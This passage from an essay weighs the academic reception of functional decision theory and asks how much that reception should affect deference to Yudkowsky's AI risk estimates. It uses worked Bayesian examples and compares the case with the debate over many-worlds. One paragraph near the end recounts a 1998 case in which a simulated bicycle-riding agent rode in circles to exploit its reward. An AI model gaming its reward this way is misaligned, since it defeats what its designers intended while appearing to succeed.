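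This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because MIRI wasn't interested only in procedures. Garfinkel pointed out that the FDT paper was apparently pitched at philosophers, and that its abstract describes it as a study of "normative principles". Philosophers understandably judged it as one. Levinstein and Soares likewise present FDT as a rival to the "leading contenders as theories of rational action". The 2026 post *Functional Decision Theory* makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that anyone interested only in programming an AI should not "purport to be giving a decision theory that is superior" to the philosophers' own.

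Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, rejected this excuse. He thought the question of what makes a decision good is the same for brains and machines, and that MIRI's researchers cared mainly about the criterion for a good decision. He placed FDT in a "success-first" tradition within academic philosophy, which judges a decision theory by how well the agents who use it fare. On his account, academics ought to be interested in FDT. He partly blamed MIRI for the lack of contact, saying it was not very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in the effort.

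Bensinger's main argument against CDT was that its followers would want to replace it with something strange. A CDT agent who can rewrite herself today has reason to become someone who takes one box against any predictor who examines her tomorrow, because the rewriting will affect the forecast. She will still plan to take both boxes if the predictor made the forecast yesterday, so she treats two otherwise identical problems differently because of the date. Garfinkel did not see why an ugly procedure should count against the criterion that recommends it. He gave more weight to the principle that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse, but he had no argument for this beyond intuition. FDT violates that principle in MacAskill's bomb case.

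By the end of the exchange he was less sure that the rival criteria would always recommend building the same AI. He also accepted that there might be no correct criterion. In that case the academic literature would be about a question with no answer, and academics' verdict on FDT would matter much less. But FDT would not be the correct criterion either.

The distinction between criteria for judging choices and procedures for making them explains why FDT attracts people who want to build agents more than people who want to evaluate choices. But defenders like Bensinger offer FDT as a criterion, so the distinction cannot protect it from objections to it as one.

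### An advance or a puzzle

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong, suggests that MIRI "perhaps mispositioned FDT" by presenting it as a clear advance. He thinks academics might have been more interested to hear that this line of thinking had turned one major open problem into many. He lists seven problems, has seen no definitive solution to any of them, and is not sure that UDT is on the right track.

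One of the seven bears directly on the claim that FDT agents do better than others. Imagine a large population in which nearly everyone follows FDT, a few people follow CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. Pairs of strangers face the prisoner's dilemma with the terms Schwarz gave the woman and her clone: one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and nothing or ten if only one confesses. If 99% of the prisoners follow FDT, their best shared policy is to stay silent, since confessing would get them all five years. The average sentences are then:

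- FDT prisoners: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 years
- CDT prisoners: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 years

The CDT prisoners do far better, though only because there are so few of them. A defender of FDT can reply that in a population of only CDT agents, each would serve five years. That is true, but it means that which theory is more successful depends on the comparison one chooses, and MIRI gave no hint of this difficulty in its announcement.

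Dai has also wondered publicly about academia's "blind spots", since no academic seemed to regard the ideas behind UDT as the field's most promising direction. Other LessWrong users replied that academics had discussed similar ideas for decades. The closest well-known one is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute agent carries out a plan she has adopted even when abandoning it would now serve her better, so if she planned to refuse blackmailers, she refuses when one arrives. Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory, from 2010, tells agents to do what they would earlier have bound themselves to do. One user noted that these parallels appear in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introductory article on dynamic choice, and suggested that academics might ask how big LessWrong's own blind spots were.

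Dai answered that academics had the components of UDT and FDT but had not combined them. Those components are sticking to the best plan and the idea that an agent should think of herself as an algorithm that others may also be running. He added that Levinstein and Soares had found nothing equivalent in the literature, and that their reviewers had let them present FDT as new. He is right that resolute choice is not FDT, because resolute choice requires an agent to keep to her plan but doesn't require it to be the plan that had the highest expected utility before she learned anything.

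These parallels weaken the suggestion that academics have never considered such views. One of the LessWrong users, who knew the academic literature, believed that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or incoherent. If so, specialists had examined and mostly rejected half of FDT long before MIRI named the theory. Their lack of enthusiasm for the other half is less informative, because fewer of them have studied it.

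In October 2022, Schwarz wrote that, in his experience, one reason for FDT's lack of traction was the "hubris" with which people usually defend it. He was replying to a commenter on his blog who had called his mistakes about FDT "very concerning". The commenter had compared thought experiments to the tests programmers run on software, and claimed that FDT passes them all while its rivals do not. Schwarz also objected that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that FDT was still only a sketch.

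Poor presentation and arrogant defenders would both put academics off a theory whether or not it was true, so the neglect counts less against FDT to the extent that they explain it. They are a weaker defense of Yudkowsky, who was first author of a paper that announced a superior theory while overlooking some of its closest predecessors. Dai, who shares most of his starting points, thinks the same ideas warranted much more puzzlement. The hubris Schwarz describes is that of FDT's defenders generally, so it is poor evidence about Yudkowsky himself, but the paper's tone is better evidence about him.

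### Support outside the universities

A reader of the 2026 post claimed, plausibly, that many accomplished philosophers now do some of their work outside universities. The reader also claimed that a good share of them accept some form of FDT, but this needs names or a survey to support it. "Some form of FDT" is also ambiguous. Garfinkel's distinction allows that a philosopher at an AI company might want to build agents that act as FDT recommends while rejecting FDT as a criterion.

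Ben Levinstein may still be the nearest thing to an FDT supporter in academia. His University of Illinois profile page describes him as a proponent of FDT "on some days", though the 2026 post does not count him as one.

FDT has able supporters who are not academic philosophers. A commenter on omnizoid's 2023 post listed Dai, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Benya Fallenstein as people who had studied Yudkowsky's decision theories at length and found them compelling or at least not obviously wrong. The commenter argued that if the theories had easy disproofs, all four must have missed them. Someone else replied that the four had joined this line of research because they already shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, and that very clever people could easily make the subtle mistake of talking past the other theories.

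The list is good evidence that FDT is not a simple blunder. It is weaker evidence that academics are wrong to reject it, because most of these people came to decision theory through the community that produced FDT, and even Dai and Demski have serious reservations about how MIRI presented it. According to the 2026 post, many newcomers to decision theory find something like FDT attractive, but the experts who study it nearly always reject it. If that is right, FDT would have many intelligent supporters among non-specialists even if it were wrong.

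## What a verdict on decision theory says about AI risk estimates

FDT's reception counts against deferring to Yudkowsky on AI risk only if it lowers a reader's confidence in FDT, and that lower confidence makes them trust his judgment about AI risk less. Even for a reader who accepts that the reception is some evidence against FDT, the evidence weakens at each step. The example below shows roughly how much, using invented probabilities that readers can replace with their own.

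### A worked example

Start with a 50% credence that FDT is a good theory. Academics might well ignore a theory that lives mainly on websites whatever its merits, so suppose they would neglect it with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.95 if it is bad. By Bayes' theorem, the credence that FDT is good, given the neglect, is:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

Neglect therefore lowers the credence only from 50% to about 46%. Strong objections that nobody has answered are better evidence against FDT. Suppose the probability that they would go unanswered is 0.3 if FDT is good and 0.8 if it is bad. Then they lower the credence from 50% to about 27%. Counting the neglect as well would give 24%, but that is probably too low, because when few people study a theory, there are also few people to answer objections to it.

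Suppose that Yudkowsky is a reliable judge of AI risk with probability 0.6 if FDT is good and 0.5 if it is bad. At the start, the chance that he is reliable is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55%. Neglect lowers this to about 54.6%, and the unanswered objections lower it to about 52.7%. Even proof that FDT is a bad theory would lower it only to 50%.

The drop in his reliability equals the drop in the credence that FDT is good, multiplied by the gap between the two reliability figures. That gap is only 10 percentage points here, and the table compares it with a gap of 60 points.

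| Chance that Yudkowsky is reliable on AI risk | 0.6 if FDT is good, 0.5 if bad | 0.8 if FDT is good, 0.2 if bad |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55% | 50% |
| After neglect alone | 54.6% | 47.4% |
| After unanswered objections alone | 52.7% | 36.4% |
| If FDT is certainly bad | 50% | 20% |

The right-hand column suits someone who thinks decision theory and AI forecasting require almost the same ability, and who knows little else about Yudkowsky. Anyone who has studied his past predictions about technology has more direct evidence of how well he forecasts, so FDT should change their mind less.

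A reader could also ask, whatever the theory's merits, whether Yudkowsky is prone to overconfidence, since that fault is more likely to affect his judgment on other subjects. Suppose an overconfident person would make claims as strong as those in the FDT paper with probability 0.7, and a well-calibrated person with probability 0.3. Someone who starts out 50% sure that he is overconfident ends up 70% sure, and someone who was already 80% sure after reading Garfinkel's six examples ends up about 90% sure. This is a stronger case than one based on the theory's quality, but most of the evidence comes from what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. The paper's reception adds to it only by suggesting to outsiders that the claims were too strong.

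Small changes in reliability also have little effect on the final estimate of risk. Garfinkel thought it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%. Suppose a reader's own figure is 5%, Yudkowsky's is 99%, and the reader gives Yudkowsky's figure a fifth of the weight. The weighted average is 23.8%. If the unanswered objections lead the reader to reduce that weight in proportion to Yudkowsky's reliability, the average falls to about 23.0% in the first version of the example and 18.7% in the second.

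### What deference is for

Richard Ngo's main objection to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* was that deference should not work like this kind of averaging. He argued that in big-picture forecasting, deferring to people mostly helps us decide which ideas and arguments to take seriously, because there are so many possible ideas, and that what credences to put on them matters less. Very few people had produced important early ideas about AI risk, and Yudkowsky was one of them. Ngo called a mixed track record "the price of entry" to a new field, and thought most researchers with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He also worried that scoring people on such records would favour those who say little or repeat what others believe, so we would end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

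Garfinkel did not dispute Ngo's case that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but replied that whether Yudkowsky's credences deserved unusual weight was a separate question. He said effective altruists had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed a good estimate of its size.

Garfinkel later said that, other things being equal, he would defer somewhat more to pioneers, but he gave some reasons why they can be worse judges of their own ideas. They may be attached to the ideas, or may have been early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. They have also had less chance to show open-mindedness than people who started out dismissive and changed their minds. He did not think, for example, that the first person to take the lab-leak theory of covid seriously was necessarily the best judge of whether it was true.

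Someone can admire FDT and still distrust Yudkowsky's estimates. One reader of omnizoid's 2023 post agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, including about AI, but thought FDT was a reasonable contribution and perhaps the best available guess at how optimal agents would decide. On Ngo's view, such a contribution could count in Yudkowsky's favour even if the theory's critics are right, though he would get less credit for originality because philosophers had already proposed similar theories. On Garfinkel's view, originality doesn't matter, and FDT counts against Yudkowsky if he was surer of it than his arguments justified.

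Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo's position suited people looking for new research ideas but not people who had to make decisions now. He gave the example of a funder deciding whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money to AI. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity matters in the long run only if AI doesn't do so anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's, such work has only one ten-thousandth of the value it would have without AI risk. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value.

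Ngo answered that the funder should not take one number from Yudkowsky's worldview and ignore the rest. As Ngo understood him, Yudkowsky also thinks money can do very little to reduce AI risk, which weakens the case for moving the funds. Ngo would work out what someone with each worldview would recommend and then look for a compromise. He thought exact credences often make little difference to these recommendations. For example, someone who expects a breakthrough in nanotechnology within a decade will probably recommend working on it whether they put the chance at 50% or 90%.

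Shah accepted this as a reasonable model if it meant choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources in proportion. But he pointed out that the weights would still matter a great deal, since reducing one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves 20% of the resources. Ngo then amended the model to base the weights on how well each person's past advice would have worked out, with the accuracy of their beliefs only a rough guide to that.

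Under Shah's version, FDT's reception would move some money, though probably not much. If a funder gives Yudkowsky half the weight and adjusts it in proportion to his reliability, the unanswered objections would move about 2% of the budget in the first version of the worked example and about 14% with the wider gap. Moving 20% in the first version would require his reliability to fall from 55% to 33%, but it can't fall below 50%.

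Under Ngo's amended version, the funder would ask whether MIRI's work on decision theory was a good use of its time. Academics' views on Newcomb's problem do not settle that question, because a theory can fail as an account of rational choice and still draw attention to problems that an AI's designers would need to solve.

### Many worlds and one theory of choice

The dispute over quantum mechanics in the same comment thread is a useful comparison, because it also concerns Yudkowsky's confidence about an unsettled question outside AI. The equations of quantum mechanics describe a particle as in a combination of states, yet a measurement finds it in only one. On the many-worlds interpretation, the equations apply to everything, including the person measuring, and every outcome occurs in its own branch of the universe. Yudkowsky called this "an obvious fact" for anyone who had a few basic ideas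 straight.

Scott Aaronson thought Yudkowsky too sure of many-worlds, but praised his essays on the subject as enjoyable and mostly right on the technical points. Aaronson gives his own reasons for caution in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, which responds to proponents such as the physicist David Deutsch and does not name Yudkowsky. These proponents compare doubters to people who refused to accept that the earth goes round the sun. Aaronson agrees that many-worlds is the most straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory holds at every scale, but physicists have not tested it at every scale. He describes a proposed experiment to check whether a gravitational field can be in two states at once. If the expected interference pattern did not appear, the case for parallel worlds could collapse overnight, whereas he can think of no plausible discovery that would put the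 earth back at the centre. He gave odds of about 50/50 that quantum mechanics extends unchanged to the scale of everyday life.

Aaronson adds that even theoretical physicists tend to hide premises and skip over gaps in their arguments, and that they rarely get far without checking their ideas against nature. Decision theorists cannot check FDT this way, so they have even more reason for caution.

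The former physicist who defended Yudkowsky in the comments rejected the charge of overconfidence. He argued that if some mathematicians believed that 5 + 5 = 11, those who said flatly that it was 10 would deserve more credit than those who said so with polite humility. Likewise, he said, if careful thought shows that many-worlds is right, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for having been so sure.

Another commenter replied that someone can be right and still have been too sure. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.999 and someone says 0.9999999. One standard way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Compared with a forecast of 0.999, the forecast of 0.9999999 scores only about 0.001 points higher if the claim is true, but about 9.2 points lower if it is false. The physicist is right that confidence in a true claim earns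 extra credit, but near certainty that credit is tiny compared with the possible loss. Yudkowsky did not attach a number to his belief in many-worlds, so nobody can score it this way.

Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong to compare many-worlds to the claim that the earth goes round the sun, because we can be sure of the earth's orbit even if we are deeply wrong about physics. He seems right about that, and right to doubt that many-worlds belongs in a track record, since an unresolved question can't count as a failed prediction. But we can still ask whether the evidence justified Yudkowsky's confidence at the time, which Garfinkel thought was a proper question about anyone's record.

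That question is harder for Yudkowsky to answer about FDT than about many-worlds. Many-worlds is a leading interpretation of quantum mechanics, and some prominent physicists think it is the only one that makes sense, so critics mainly object to how sure he was. With FDT, most specialists who have spoken publicly also reject the theory itself. But far more physicists have thought about many-worlds than decision theorists have thought about FDT, so FDT's lack of academic supporters is weaker evidence against it than it would be against an interpretation of quantum mechanics.

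The physicist also argued that people can be justifiably sure of something without having studied the other side. He was certain that no God listens to prayers, although he had read almost no theology and could not have made the believers' case convincingly. A defender of FDT could reason similarly about the academic literature on CDT, but that reasoning would not support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to have improved on CDT. A commenter who thought a 99% credence in many-worlds was defensible thought the real problem was how Yudkowsky described people who disagreed with him.

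### Whether reliability carries over

Garfinkel wanted people to look at a thinker's track record "at least within the relevant domain", and decision theory and AI forecasting are different domains. Estimating AI risk requires knowledge of how AI systems learn and behave, and a sense of how technologies develop, neither of which is needed to be right about Newcomb's problem. But both subjects require long chains of abstract argument, and in both Yudkowsky has had to decide how far to trust his own reasoning when many experts disagree with it.

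How much these shared skills matter depends on how much of Yudkowsky's case for AI risk rests on abstract argument. People debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum after he and Soares made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The founders of the AI company Mechanize complained that the book offered almost no empirical research. One commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are much more capable.

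The reply is reasonable, but it makes FDT more relevant. If readers must rely on Yudkowsky's abstract reasoning because decisive observations aren't available yet, they have more reason to care how it has fared elsewhere. Still, researchers can test parts of the AI case on existing systems, which they can't do with the claim that taking one box is rational.

Another commenter in that discussion challenged Yudkowsky's originality on AI itself. Researchers had already reported in the 1990s that AI systems found unintended ways to score well on the goals they were given, which some people credit Yudkowsky or MIRI with predicting. In a 1998 paper, an AI was learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards the target but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. This resembles Schwarz's discovery that philosophers had already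 proposed theories close to FDT. It weakens Ngo's case for deferring to Yudkowsky as an innovator, but only slightly, because noticing that a program exploits its reward is very different from arguing that a superintelligent one could kill everyone.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. When a reviewer called them overconfident, a defender of the book replied that they were not asking readers to adopt a confidence of over 90%. FDT's reception matters very little to readers who can judge the book's arguments directly, but it matters more to those who cannot and have to decide how far to trust Yudkowsky and Soares.

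Those readers should also consider that critics chose the examples. Omnizoid picked three subjects on which he thought Yudkowsky was badly wrong, and the commenter who raised many-worlds wanted to illustrate what they saw as a general pattern of overconfidence. Garfinkel admitted that someone might be able to compile an equally unflattering list for any public intellectual. He had not wanted to spend the time on a thorough count even of Yudkowsky's predictions about technology, and a fair count of Yudkowsky's views on everything else would take much longer.
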